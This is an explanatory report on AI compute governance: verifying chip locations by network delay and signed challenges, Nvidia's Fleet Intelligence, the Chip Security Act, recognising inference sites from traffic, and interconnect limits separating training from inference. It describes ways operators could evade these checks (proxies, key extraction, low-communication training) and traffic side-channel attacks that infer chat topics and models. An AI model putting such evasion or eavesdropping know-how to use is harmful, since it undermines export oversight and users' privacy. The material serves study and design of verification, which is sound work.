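Looking up an address in a location database is faster than measuring the delay to it, but much less reliable. The registry entry for an address usually gives only the location of the holder's office. Network operators can also publish location feeds, which are files listing where they use each block of addresses. Database companies draw on these feeds, but operators may let them go out of date or deliberately falsify them.

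Location databases are unreliable for cloud addresses even when everyone is honest. A provider can move a block of addresses from one region to another, and the database may list the old region for some time. Providers can also announce the same address from many sites at once so that each user reaches the nearest one, which means the address has no single correct location.

Proxies, servers that relay traffic for someone else, cause the same error as the VPNs on the Bitcoin mining map. A lookup locates the proxy, but the machine behind it may be on another continent. GeoComply's *Location verification for export controls* criticizes address databases for the same reason, though the company sells a delay-based alternative.

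Router names and facility lists can support a location estimate, as they can in the search for unknown clusters. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) treats data about network infrastructure as a useful check on delay measurements, but insufficient on its own.

### Tests on proxies, databases and landmarks

*How to Catch when Proxies Lie*, by Weinberg and colleagues (2018), is the best-known test of false locations. Commercial proxy services advertise servers in many countries because customers want to appear to be there. Weinberg's group measured the network delay to 2,269 servers from seven of these services and used it to compare where each server could be with where it was advertised. A third of the servers were definitely not in the advertised country, and another third might not have been. Many were in countries such as Germany and the Netherlands,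 where hosting is cheap and reliable. Location databases mostly agreed with the operators' claims, so looking the servers up would have missed much of the deception.

For someone looking for AI clusters, the uncertain third matters as much as the proven third. The measurements couldn't determine where the uncertain servers were, even though the group could test them freely and the servers had to respond to do their job.

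*RIPE Atlas Measurements and Geolocation Providers* (2026) uses the same idea to check geolocation databases. RIPE Atlas now has over 14,000 devices, and anyone can download its measurements. For each address that these devices have timed, the researchers work out the area allowed by the delays and check whether a database's location falls inside it. This can show that a location is wrong but not that it is right, and if the nearest device is far away, the area may cover several countries. The researchers limit their conclusions to addresses that RIPE Atlas users chose to measure, which are not a random sample of the Internet.

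The landmarks' recorded positions can also be wrong. The people who host RIPE Atlas devices report the positions themselves, and may forget to update them after moving house. A circle drawn around the wrong city can exclude the true location of every machine measured from that device. *Rooting Out Incorrect RIPE Atlas Probe Geolocations* (2024) checks for these errors by timing replies from the root servers, which sit at the top of the Internet's naming system. Each device automatically contacts the root servers every four minutes, and the replies identify which server answered. If a reply arrives sooner than light could have made the trip between the reported positions of the device and the server, at least one of those positions must be false.

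Any machine can make these tests harder by waiting before it answers. The added delay only enlarges the circle given by the pure bound, but it can move a calibrated estimate to a different place. *Dude, Where's That IP?* (Gill et al., 2010) tested such attacks and found that attackers had to trade accuracy in placing the false location against the risk of detection. Methods that combined delays with traced routes did worse against an attacker, because they gave the target more inputs to falsify. A verifier facing a dishonest operator may therefore do better using delays alone.

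### How a chip can sign its reply

An ordinary timing test locates whatever machine sends the reply. An operator that puts a proxy in Singapore in front of accelerators in another country will appear, to this test, to be in Singapore. Proposals for AI chips solve this by requiring a reply that only the chip can produce. Recent accelerators contain a secret cryptographic key, different in every chip, with which they can prove their identity. The check has four steps:

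1. A landmark sends the chip a new random number, the challenge, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key.
3. The signature travels back to the landmark, which stops the clock.
4. The verifier confirms that the signature belongs to that chip and converts the delay into a maximum distance.

Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance. A proxy near the landmark can't sign the number, so it has to forward the challenge to the chip, and the extra travel adds to the delay. Signing also takes time, and each millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the circle's radius unless the verifier knows how much to subtract.

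Satellite positioning such as GPS suits this purpose badly, though it would be more precise than measuring delay. Data centres block the signals, and IAPS cites researchers who built equipment to fake GPS signals for about $200. Delay-based checks probably need only software and a network of landmarks, with no new hardware in the chip.

The cost estimates are low but inconsistent. In 2024 IAPS expected a system aimed only at smuggling to cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates up to $1 million to develop the chip software, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Even the higher estimate is small compared with the profits of the companies that would pay it.

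Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version has worked on Nvidia's H100. They rate the method as highly effective and think it could be in use within about a year. Scher and Thiergart put it two to four years away and call its precision relatively low. Much of this disagreement is about what the method is for. Avellar and Grunewald want to know whether a chip has left its permitted country, which in most places takes far less precision than finding the building.

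### What a valid reply proves

A valid reply proves that the chip's key was within a certain distance of the landmark when it signed the challenge. If the key can't leave the chip, the chip was also within that distance.

Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, question that condition. They warn that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key, and could then use a copy to answer from an approved country while the chip worked elsewhere. They propose identifying chips by small physical differences instead of a stored key. Their prototype recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests, so it is unclear how well it would distinguish the many thousands of chips in a large data centre.

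A private fibre line can also undermine the timing, because it avoids much of the congestion and detour on the public Internet. Its signals can't travel faster than light in fibre, but they can beat a limit that the verifier calibrated on slower public connections. An attacker who takes over a landmark can falsify its measurements. IAPS therefore expects delay checks to deter most adversaries, but thinks moderately and highly capable ones could still manipulate them. It thinks a central record of which chips belong where would make large-scale deception impractical for most non-state adversaries.

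The reply does not show what the chip is computing. It would look the same from an accelerator in the middle of a training run as from one that had been idle for a week. It also does not show whether two chips are working together. If all 8,192 accelerators in the example cluster answered a landmark within 0.8 milliseconds, each would be within 80 kilometres of it, but they might be in one hall or spread over a dozen buildings around a large city. IAPS suggests that regulators could use location checks to spot large clusters and roughly estimate the size of the models trained there. Delay measurements are rarely precise to within several kilometres, however, and IAPS says the approach becomes impractical if the precision is worse than that.

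A delay check can't locate a chip that doesn't reply. The chip may be broken, switched off, disconnected from the Internet or in a smuggler's warehouse, and the check can't distinguish between these. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the method can't follow chips during shipping and storage, since they have to be installed and connected before they can reply. This gap matters because smugglers often divert chips on the way to the customer. A missing reply can still prompt an inspection if the verifier knows the chip exists and who was supposed to have it.

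### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia announced monitoring software for its data-centre chips in December 2025. The software was optional, customers installed it themselves, and it could read data from the chips but not change how they worked. Nvidia stressed that its chips contained no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, by Jacobs, noted that an operator with something to hide could decline to install the software, which weakens it as a tool against smuggling.

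The product, now called Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. A program on each server sends data on the chips' health and use to Nvidia's cloud service. In a technical post, Nvidia says the chips can also sign a report on their configuration, which Nvidia checks to confirm that they are genuine and that nobody has tampered with them. Signed reports work only on the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The H100s in the example cluster could join the service but couldn't provide signed reports through it.

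It's less clear how the software determines location. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes the original design as using network delays, along with other data from the chips, to estimate where they are. Avellar and Grunewald give a similar account, with delays measured to servers that Nvidia runs. But Nvidia's technical post describes a dashboard that groups machines by the site the customer enrolled them under, and it doesn't mention timing. A site name typed in by a customer would be much weaker evidence than a measured delay.

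In November 2026 Nvidia began requiring some customers to use the Fleet Intelligence software. Tom's Hardware reported, citing Bloomberg, that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners. Nvidia still did not automatically receive location data from every user. On 30 November it extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI computing power) outside the United States. They will have to use the software to show where their chips are when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls, carries out an audit.

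TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips, about 12 times as many as the example cluster has. Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery, but hasn't disclosed any penalties for customers who refuse to comply. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia hasn't given a start date or explained how it will verify locations during audits.

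The new rule addresses part of Jacobs's objection, since a foreign neocloud that buys from Nvidia can no longer decline. But a company that obtains chips through a chain of shell companies has made no such promise to Nvidia.

### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress has meanwhile been working on a legal requirement for chip location verification. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group proposed a matching bill in the House, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. That July, the White House's AI Action Plan called on the government to explore location verification for advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House bill 42 to 0 in March 2026.

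Accounts differ on what the bill requires. Avellar and Grunewald quote a clause that requires "mechanisms that implement location verification", using techniques that are feasible when the law takes effect. They conclude that a delay check would qualify but that the bill also allows other methods. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which relies on a press release from the bill's supporters, also describes location verification as a requirement. But ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* describes the version the committee passed as a light-touch one that accepts some existing security practices instead of forcing companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown.

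By November the bill was part of the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) noted that the Trump administration had discussed the measure with lawmakers without endorsing it. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed in early December to include it in the final text. The Act was then likely to become law, but neither chamber had voted on the final package.

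Eastland describes the bill at this stage as requiring exported chips to have a mechanism for "location tracking or inventory monitoring". If the Commerce Department accepts inventory software alone, a company could comply without anyone measuring a delay.

Supporters point mainly to the scale of smuggling. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 advanced chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, to China in 2024. That many chips would fill 17 clusters like the example. Supporters also say that BIS lacks the staff to track so many chips by hand, while an automatic check takes little work to repeat.

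In-person inspections can also fail. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the men are accused of showing inspectors dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers in place of equipment that had already left. A dummy server with copied identifiers still couldn't sign a challenge.

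An industry group that includes Nvidia had objected that chip tracking was untested and might not be technically feasible. Delay checks are still untested at scale, since the public evidence consists of a rudimentary prototype and Nvidia hasn't published any accuracy figures. The claim that tracking might not be feasible is harder to maintain now that Nvidia itself promises to verify the locations of its foreign customers' chips. The more serious technical doubt is whether delay checks would work against states, which can afford private lines and key extraction and may not care much about getting caught.

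Location checks also miss companies that use chips abroad without importing any. A Chinese developer can rent accelerators in a Malaysian data centre over the Internet, and a location check would correctly place every chip there in Malaysia. A US Commerce Department rule on remote access, in force since 19 November 2026, is meant to prevent this. Enforcing it requires knowing who the customers are and what they run.

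## Recognising a site that serves users

A data centre that serves a language model sends out a constant stream of answers, which makes serving the easiest kind of AI work to notice from outside. It is much harder to tell which model a site serves, or what a site without that stream is doing.

### The volume of answers

nacicankaya bases the estimate of less than 1 gigabit a second for 256 accelerators on figures that DeepSeek published about its own service, which reads prompts and generates answers on separate machines. Each machine has eight accelerators and can read about 73,700 tokens a second or generate about 14,800. The calculation applies these rates to a standard group of 32 machines with Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100. If 6 machines read and 26 generate, the group produces

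26 × 14,800 ≈ 385,000 tokens a second.

Each token travels in a message of its own. In OpenAI's format the message also contains an identifier, a time and the model's name, so it takes 228 characters to deliver the word "Hello". At a rounded 250 bytes per token, the group sends

385,000 × 250 bytes ≈ 96 megabytes a second ≈ 0.77 gigabits a second.

A site with 200,000 accelerators has about 780 such groups and would send roughly 600 gigabits a second. The example cluster has 32 groups and would send about 25 gigabits a second. Prompts use much less bandwidth because a whole prompt fits in one message. At 4 bytes a token, the six reading machines receive only 1.8 megabytes a second.

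nacicankaya describes the result as the minimum traffic for a site that does nothing but inference. Other traffic comes on top, and operators don't publish how much.

### What the estimate depends on

The message format matters most, since the text itself makes up less than 2% of the 250 bytes. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes capping the external bandwidth of declared data centres. It includes a second estimate, which the company says came from an AI research tool, for a rack of 72 newer accelerators serving a larger model. The rack produces about 100,000 output tokens a second, which is within 10% of nacicankaya's rate per accelerator. But Lucid counts about 4 bytes per token plus a modest overhead, so its rack sends only 1 to 2 megabytes a second. Traffic per accelerator is therefore 13 to 27 times higher in nacicankaya's estimate than in Lucid's.

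Real services cover most of this range. *Whisper Leak*, by the Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025), measured how 28 commercial models sent their answers. Twenty-one of them put about one token in each message, while Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash put in about 55. If 55 tokens share one wrapper of the size OpenAI uses, the average falls from 250 bytes a token to under 10.

Output also depends on how many people are using the service. Lucid's rack completes about 90 rounds of computation a second, and each round adds one token to every answer in progress, so reaching 100,000 tokens a second requires more than 1,000 simultaneous answers. With 50, the rack would send about a twentieth as much, although all of it would still be switched on and reserved for the service.

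How fast a cluster generates answers also depends on the model. DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts model uses 37 billion parameters for each token. The example run's dense model uses all 400 billion, which takes about eleven times the arithmetic, so the same cluster would generate its answers much more slowly. Some services also hide a model's intermediate reasoning from users, so those tokens occupy the accelerators but never leave the site.

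Images can increase traffic. A small, fast image generator that nacicankaya ran on H100s produced about 300 times as much data per accelerator-hour as a language model sending bare text, or about five times as much as one sending individually wrapped tokens. Compression would reduce the image data. Images in prompts add to incoming traffic, which Lucid expects to be 30 to 60 megabytes a second per rack.

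Neither estimate covers video. A ten-second clip at 5 megabits a second takes about 6 megabytes, roughly the same amount of data as 25,000 wrapped tokens. An accelerator generates that many tokens in about 17 seconds at DeepSeek's rate, so video would raise the traffic only if an accelerator could generate such a clip in less time than that.

Agents are programs in which a model carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. If the tools run elsewhere, the site sends them only short instructions, which Lucid treats as negligible traffic. If the tools run inside the site, every page and file they fetch also crosses its network boundary.

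These figures give the following rough totals for the example cluster. The second and third rows scale up Lucid's rack and probably overstate what H100s could do.

| Work on the 8,192 accelerators | Data out | Data in |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, one message per token | 25 Gbit/s | 0.5 Gbit/s |
| Chat, little packaging | 1–2 Gbit/s | 5 Gbit/s |
| Chat with many pictures in the prompts | 1–2 Gbit/s | 27–55 Gbit/s |
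| Example training run, with a daily off-site backup | 0.6 Gbit/s | 0.04 Gbit/s |

With little packaging, the serving site may send less than twice as much as the training site, instead of 40 times as much. The direction of the traffic isn't conclusive either, because a chat service may send far more than it receives or the reverse, and a training site that backs up its checkpoints also sends more than it receives.

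### What encryption leaves visible

Web services encrypt their traffic with TLS, which hides the content of each message but adds only a small, constant number of bytes, so an observer can still work out the content's length. This reveals more than usual with language models because they generate one token at a time and services send each token immediately to shorten the wait, as *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) describes. The sizes of the messages then depend on the lengths of the tokens, and the gaps between messages depend on the model's speed.

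Encryption doesn't hide how traffic changes over the day. People use chat services mostly when they are awake, so a site that serves one region should be busier during that region's day than at night. Traffic would vary less at a site that serves users worldwide or fills its quiet hours with jobs that can wait.

A carrier's flow records are enough to show a daily rhythm, but the experiments on topics and models need the size and arrival time of every packet or message.

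### Inferring the topic of a chat

McDonald and Bar Or tested whether an observer could pick out encrypted chats about one sensitive subject. They prepared 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each version 100 times to each of the 28 models. They mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained three kinds of classifier using only the sizes of the messages in the replies and the intervals between them. They held back 20 versions of the question for the test.

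Their score measures how well a classifier finds the target chats without raising false alarms. A perfect classifier gets 100%, and guessing gets about 50%. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. Sizes usually revealed more than timing. For Mistral Large, one classifier scored 100% from sizes alone and 64% from timing alone. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, timing revealed slightly more, and one classifier scored 83% from timing and 79% from sizes. Gemini sent about 18 tokens per message, which blurred the word lengths.

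In real traffic the target chats would be rare. McDonald and Bar Or project that, with 10,000 other chats for every target, an observer could find 5% to 20% of the targets for 17 of the models without any false alarms. They warn that this is an extrapolation. At that ratio, if an observer finds 20% of the targets and wants at least half of the alarms to be correct, the classifier can flag no more than one unrelated chat in 50,000. The experiment had fewer than 12,000 unrelated questions per model, too few to measure a rate that low.

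The pattern of token-by-token streaming survives encryption, so it could help show that a language model is answering. For someone investigating a data centre, this is more useful than knowing the topic of one chat. But the experiment only compared chats with other chats, so it doesn't show how often an observer would mistake some other kind of streaming for a language model.

### Identifying the model

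Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Have Rhythm*, tried to identify models from the intervals between their tokens. They ran 16 small open models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, on one Nvidia RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card. Larger models took longer per token, and even models of similar size had recognisably different rhythms. They then moved the client farther away, first to another machine on the same local network and then from Qatar to Sweden. The table gives the mean interval and its standard deviation for the fastest and slowest models.

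| Connection | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Same machine | 2.9 ± 0.4 ms | 9.9 ± 0.7 ms |
| Local network | 3.2 ± 5.7 ms | 10.3 ± 6.9 ms |
| Internet, Qatar to Sweden | 57 ± 101 ms | 176 ± 306 ms |

Over the Internet, Alhazbi's group measured the intervals between packets. The mean interval rose, which suggests that many tokens were sharing a packet. The models' ranges overlapped so much that simple averages no longer separated them. The group therefore calculated 36 statistics on packet sizes and timing in half-second windows, and trained a neural network on them. Most models then scored above 0.85 for both precision (the share of identifications that were right) and recall (the share of a model's traffic that the neural network identified correctly). Microsoft's Phi models, which resemble each other, scored only 0.6 to 0.7.

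The method also worked on ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, accessed through the companies' websites. A neural network trained on traffic recorded in Qatar still identified most of them on another day, and from Sweden. It mostly confused models from the same company, so it may partly have been recognising the company's servers.

Hardware affects the rhythm as much as the model does. On an ordinary processor, the small models ran about ten times slower. Alhazbi and colleagues suggest recalibrating whenever the hardware changes. An observer can do this for a public service by using it, but may have nothing to calibrate against for a closed site with unknown machines.

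*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges by sending 60 prompts to each of ten open models, 100 times each. Its classifier identified the right model 97.7% of the time, and 92.2% of the time when it had to choose between 20 models. Statistics about bursts, which are runs of consecutive packets in the same direction, were enough for 94% accuracy. Statistics about total volume and direction gave only 30%, compared with 10% for guessing. A carrier whose flow records contain only totals could therefore make no more than a weak guess.

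The test conditions were easier than an observer would face in practice. The models had about 3 to 15 billion parameters and ran on the group's own server, and the classifier had trained on every model it was asked to identify. When the group reworded the prompts, accuracy fell from 93% to 70%.

Pouryousef and colleagues conclude that the classifier recognises the whole serving system, including the software and hardware around the model. It reliably distinguished two versions of the same Qwen model but sometimes confused models with different designs. An operator that changes its serving software may therefore appear to have changed its model.

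The same study recorded teams of agents working on ten kinds of task, such as fixing bugs or analysing contracts. The classifier identified the task about 85% of the time from the traffic between the agents and the model. Accuracy fell to 52% when the agents coordinated differently from those in the training data.

If a service is open to the public, asking it questions is a simpler way to identify its model than analysing its packets. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese) could distinguish 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy from as few as eight queries. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) identifies models from the statistics of one-token replies. This test could not distinguish one company's flagship model, sold under the company's own brand, from an open Qwen model. A service under a company's own name is therefore poor evidence that the company trained a model, at that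 site or anywhere else.

### Providers' countermeasures

A provider can hide word lengths by adding random characters to each message, by sending several tokens together, or by inserting dummy packets. McDonald and Bar Or tested all three on versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which proved unusually resistant to them:

| Measure | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% |
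| Five tokens per message | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Dummy packets | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Grouping tokens worked much better for most of the other models McDonald and Bar Or tried. Of the providers they warned, OpenAI and xAI had introduced fixes by August 2025, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October. Others declined or never replied. McDonald and Bar Or collected their main results before these fixes, so the scores may be too high for these services today.

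In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that many applications remained exposed. They examined seven common ways of deploying a language model and considered only one fully defended. A small company that builds on another company's model often can't change how the answers are streamed. In tests on medical and legal applications, the researchers recovered about 70% of the information in each conversation on average.

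Some of these defences make a serving site easier to notice because they increase its traffic. Padding adds bytes to every message, and dummy packets typically doubled or tripled the traffic. Sending tokens in groups has the opposite effect, because fewer messages carry less overhead in total.

### Relay servers between the user and the site

The address a user connects to often belongs to a content delivery network, a company with servers in many cities that pass requests on to its customers' machines. In the Internet test by Alhazbi and colleagues, the client in Sweden reached the computer in Qatar through Cloudflare, one of the largest such companies. As with other proxies, looking up the address the client connected to would have located only Cloudflare's equipment.

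Timing the model's reply measures the trip to the accelerators, but it also includes the time they take to generate each token, which nacicankaya says is typically 10 to 100 milliseconds. A token that takes 50 milliseconds adds 5,000 kilometres to the radius of the circle in which the accelerators could be.

Because of this separation, an observer near the user can follow a single conversation but learns little about where the computing happens. An observer near the data centre can learn something about the site from the volume of traffic, but the answers to thousands of users may share a few connections. Pouryousef and colleagues assume that the observer can separate one exchange from the next, which may be impossible near the data centre if the operator encrypts those connections. If the operator doesn't encrypt them, the observer can read the model's name in every message that uses OpenAI's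 format, without studying packet sizes.

An observer with access to only one side can't match a public service to a building. Matching them requires records from the operator or the relay company, or equipment that logs traffic at the site's boundary.

### Sites with little user traffic

Heavy serving traffic shows that some of a site's accelerators are answering users, but not how many. At 250 bytes a token, about 8,000 busy accelerators would produce 25 gigabits a second. With Lucid's light packaging, the same traffic could take more than 100,000. Unless the observer knows the message format, a large site could therefore run a training job alongside its public service without its traffic volume looking unusual. An operator could also send meaningless encrypted data to make a site look busier than it is.

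Reasoning from a lack of traffic is even riskier. An operator may use a whole cluster for inference without serving outside users, for example to test a new model, write training text for the next one or run agents for its own engineers. At DeepSeek's rate, the example cluster would generate about 12 million tokens a second. That is about 4 terabytes of plain text a day, all of which can stay in the building.

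The accelerators might also be running thousands of small experiments, or simulations that have nothing to do with language models. They might be idle because they need repairs, electricity or customers. A carrier would see much the same small flow of data in all of these cases, and from a training run that keeps its backups on site. Traffic inside the building differs much more, since only training makes the copies of a model exchange gradients.

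## Telling training from inference by traffic volume

An observer inside the building can tell training from inference by counting the bytes that pass between groups of accelerators, without reading them, because copies of a model exchange gradients only during training. The difference in traffic is enormous for ordinary training of a large model. It shrinks when the operator uses methods that need fewer exchanges, and it can nearly disappear in reinforcement learning.

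A verifier could also use the difference in traffic between training and inference to prevent training. An interconnect limit caps the bandwidth between groups of accelerators at a level that is enough for serving users but makes exchanging gradients very slow. Each group, which proposals call a pod, has fast links inside and one slow link to everything else.

### The gap for a model the size of DeepSeek-R1

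Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the gap for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, its gradient takes up 1.342 terabytes. A group of accelerators that holds one copy of the model sends that much and receives as much at every step. If a step takes 10 seconds, the traffic is

2 × 1.342 × 10^12 bytes / 10 s ≈ 2.7 × 10^11 bytes a second.

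For inference, they assume 72 accelerators that each handle 10,000 tokens a second, which is at the high end of published benchmarks, and 2 bytes per token:

72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 × 10^6 bytes a second.

Training therefore needs almost 190,000 times as much bandwidth as inference.

All of these inputs are rough. Step times vary a lot between runs, and a ring all-reduce would double the training figure. Avesani and colleagues point out that published training reports often omit the details needed to calculate traffic. The weakest assumption is the 2 bytes per token, which covers only the token's number in the model's vocabulary. If each token leaves the pod in its own 250-byte message, as in OpenAI's format, the ratio falls to about 1,500.

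Scher and Thiergart made a similar estimate in 2024 for Llama 3.1 405B. They estimated that a pod of 128 H100s would need 131 gigabytes a second in each direction for training and 85 kilobytes a second for inference, a ratio of 1.5 million. Their ratio is larger mainly because they assumed about 300 tokens a second per accelerator, while the later estimate assumed 10,000. The two estimates aren't fully independent, since Scher supervised the later project.

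The example cluster would divide into 64 pods of 128 accelerators. If each pod holds one copy of the model, it sends about 130 gigabytes a second during training. When serving users at DeepSeek's published rate, the same pod would send 0.4 megabytes a second if it sent only token numbers, or 48 megabytes a second if it wrapped each token separately. Training produces about 2,700 times as much traffic as the higher of these two figures.

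### A test on four accelerators

Sarbakysh and Moskvin also measured the gap on real hardware. They used two machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two Nvidia A100s, joined by a single 100-gigabit Ethernet link. A small program on each machine read the network counters, and a database sampled them every 15 seconds. The charts show five-minute averages of these samples.

For training, they started from two existing language models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 3.7 billion. They spread each model's parameters across all four accelerators, so the machines had to exchange parameters as well as gradients at every step. For inference, they ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for text, an image generator, and a generator of five-second video clips.

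| Workload | Traffic between the machines |
|---|---|
| Training, either model | 2–3 GB/s |
| Text answers | about 10 kB/s |
| Images, one request every two seconds | peaks near 700 kB/s |
| Video clips | less than images, in widely spaced bursts |
| Low-communication training | almost nothing, with bursts of 150–200 MB/s |

One chart caption gives training traffic as about 1 gigabyte a second instead of 2 to 3, which would still be 100,000 times the text traffic. Sarbakysh and Moskvin set their alarm at 1 megabyte a second. All the training runs exceeded that rate, and all the inference runs stayed below it once the model had loaded.

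The inference loads were light, however. In the text test, the model received one request every two seconds and gave answers of about 500 words, or roughly 330 tokens a second. That is 165 per accelerator, about a sixtieth of the rate in the DeepSeek-R1 calculation. The image generator reached 70% of the threshold at one image every two seconds, so a machine generating images twice as fast would probably have set off the alarm. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say that the threshold is specific to their models and cluster.

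The low-communication run was an attempt to evade the alarm. It used DiLoCo, in which each machine trains on its own for many steps and then shares only the accumulated change. With one exchange every 500 steps, total traffic between the machines fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The alarm still went off, because each burst was at least 15,000 times the usual text traffic.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin call this a naive attempt. They didn't compress the exchanges, although earlier research had achieved 117-fold compression in a fine-tuning test. Scher and Thiergart think that compression and less frequent exchanges together could reduce traffic by a factor of 10,000, compared with about 100 in this test. The experiment is good evidence that a volume alarm can detect plain DiLoCo, but it doesn't show whether one could detect a run that the operator works harder to hide.

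### Where to draw the boundary

The results depend on where the verifier counts the bytes. In the Azure test, the text model fitted on one machine, so only prompts and answers crossed the link. Large services such as DeepSeek's spread each copy of a model over many machines, and a meter on any one of them would record heavy traffic all day. The verifier therefore has to measure traffic at a boundary that encloses at least one whole serving copy of the model.

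If the pod is too large, a whole training run can take place inside it. Scher and Thiergart suggest 128 H100s, the number that held one copy of Llama 3.1 405B for most of its training. One such pod could complete the example run alone, but it would take 64 times as long as the full cluster, or a little over five years. Lucid Computing suggests one rack of 72 newer accelerators. At the speed Lucid assumes for low-precision training, the rack would finish the example run in about 11 months without sending any gradients across the pod's boundary. As accelerators get faster, a pod of a given size can train larger models, so the verifier would have to keep revising the size.

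The meter also has to cover every route out of the pod, because gradients can travel over the storage or management network as easily as over the compute network. The Azure prototype monitored only the main Ethernet card and the connections inside each machine. Scher and Thiergart worry about hidden radio links, since a connection no faster than a 5G phone's could let a pod take part in distributed training. They suggest enclosing each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal shield that blocks radio signals.

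### How long to average

Training traffic comes in bursts. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) measured the traffic of a 145-billion-parameter model during one training step and found that transmission and computation alternated regularly. If the operator splits a step's data into m small batches, each accelerator has 2m blocks of communication, because each batch produces one block in the forward pass and another in the backward pass.

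A single speed reading could fall in a burst or a pause, so the averaging window should cover at least one full step. A step in the example run takes 11.9 seconds, so a five-minute window covers 25 steps. In the Azure test, the exchanges lasted only milliseconds, and averaging turned spikes near the link's full speed into a flat line at about 2 gigabytes a second.

Low-communication training needs a different averaging window. If the example run exchanged updates every 500 steps, the exchanges would be about 99 minutes apart, so most five-minute averages would be close to zero, with an occasional spike. Averaging over a day would flatten the spikes and could bring them below the threshold.

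Counting total volume avoids some of this difficulty. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's second alarm goes off when more than 2 gigabytes cross the link in an hour. That equals a steady 0.56 megabytes a second, so it is stricter than the first alarm for continuous traffic. It can also catch bursts too short for the 15-second sampling to register. They found volume alarms more reliable than alarms based on momentary speed.

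If the verifier enforces the threshold as a hard cap, sampling matters less, because the equipment can't send data faster than the cap even when no one is measuring.

### Where to set the threshold

A traffic threshold has to be above the heaviest legitimate inference and below the lightest training run that the verifier wants to stop. For a pod of 128 H100s, Scher and Thiergart estimated that inference needs 85 kilobytes a second and training needs 131 gigabytes a second. They assumed that an operator could reduce the training traffic to 13.1 megabytes a second by exchanging gradients 100 times less often and compressing them 100-fold. They chose a limit of 125 kilobytes a second (1 megabit), which would make even this reduced-traffic training about 100 times slower.

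An operator could also use pipeline parallelism between pods, so that activations cross the boundary instead of gradients. Activations in Llama 3.1 405B take up about 32 kilobytes per token, compared with about 2 bytes for the token's ID. Scher and Thiergart calculate that a model with layers less than a third as wide as Llama's could process only 12.5 tokens a second under their limit. Llama's training processed 2.6 million a second.

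Lucid instead starts with how much traffic a busy pod could legitimately need. Its heaviest case, prompts full of images, takes up to 60 megabytes a second. The proposed cap is about twice that, at 125 megabytes a second (1 gigabit a second) in each direction, averaged over 60 seconds.

The last column of the table shows how long it would take at each limit to transfer 800 gigabytes, the size of the example model and of its gradient.

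| Proposal | Accelerators inside the boundary | Limit | Limit per accelerator | Time for 800 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | 128 | 125 kB/s | 1 kB/s | 74 days |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 2 | 1 MB/s | 500 kB/s | 9 days |
| Lucid Computing | 72 | 125 MB/s | 1.7 MB/s | 1.8 hours |

All three limits would ruin an ordinary training run, which has to exchange the gradient every few seconds. Their effects on low-communication training differ greatly. The economical run that Scher and Thiergart want to stop needs 13.1 megabytes a second per pod, about a tenth of what Lucid would allow.

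Lucid's design is instead meant to stop the training of models about ten times as large as today's biggest. Lucid puts such a model at 60 trillion parameters, and training one would take at least 36 racks' worth of the accelerators' own memory. DiLoCo requires each participant to hold a complete copy of the model, so each participant would have to consist of many pods constantly exchanging activations over their slow links. Lucid would also send incoming requests to pods at random, which makes it hard for one pod to reach a specific other pod. The memory barrier wouldn't apply to the example model, which needs only about 6.4 terabytes for training and would fit in one rack.

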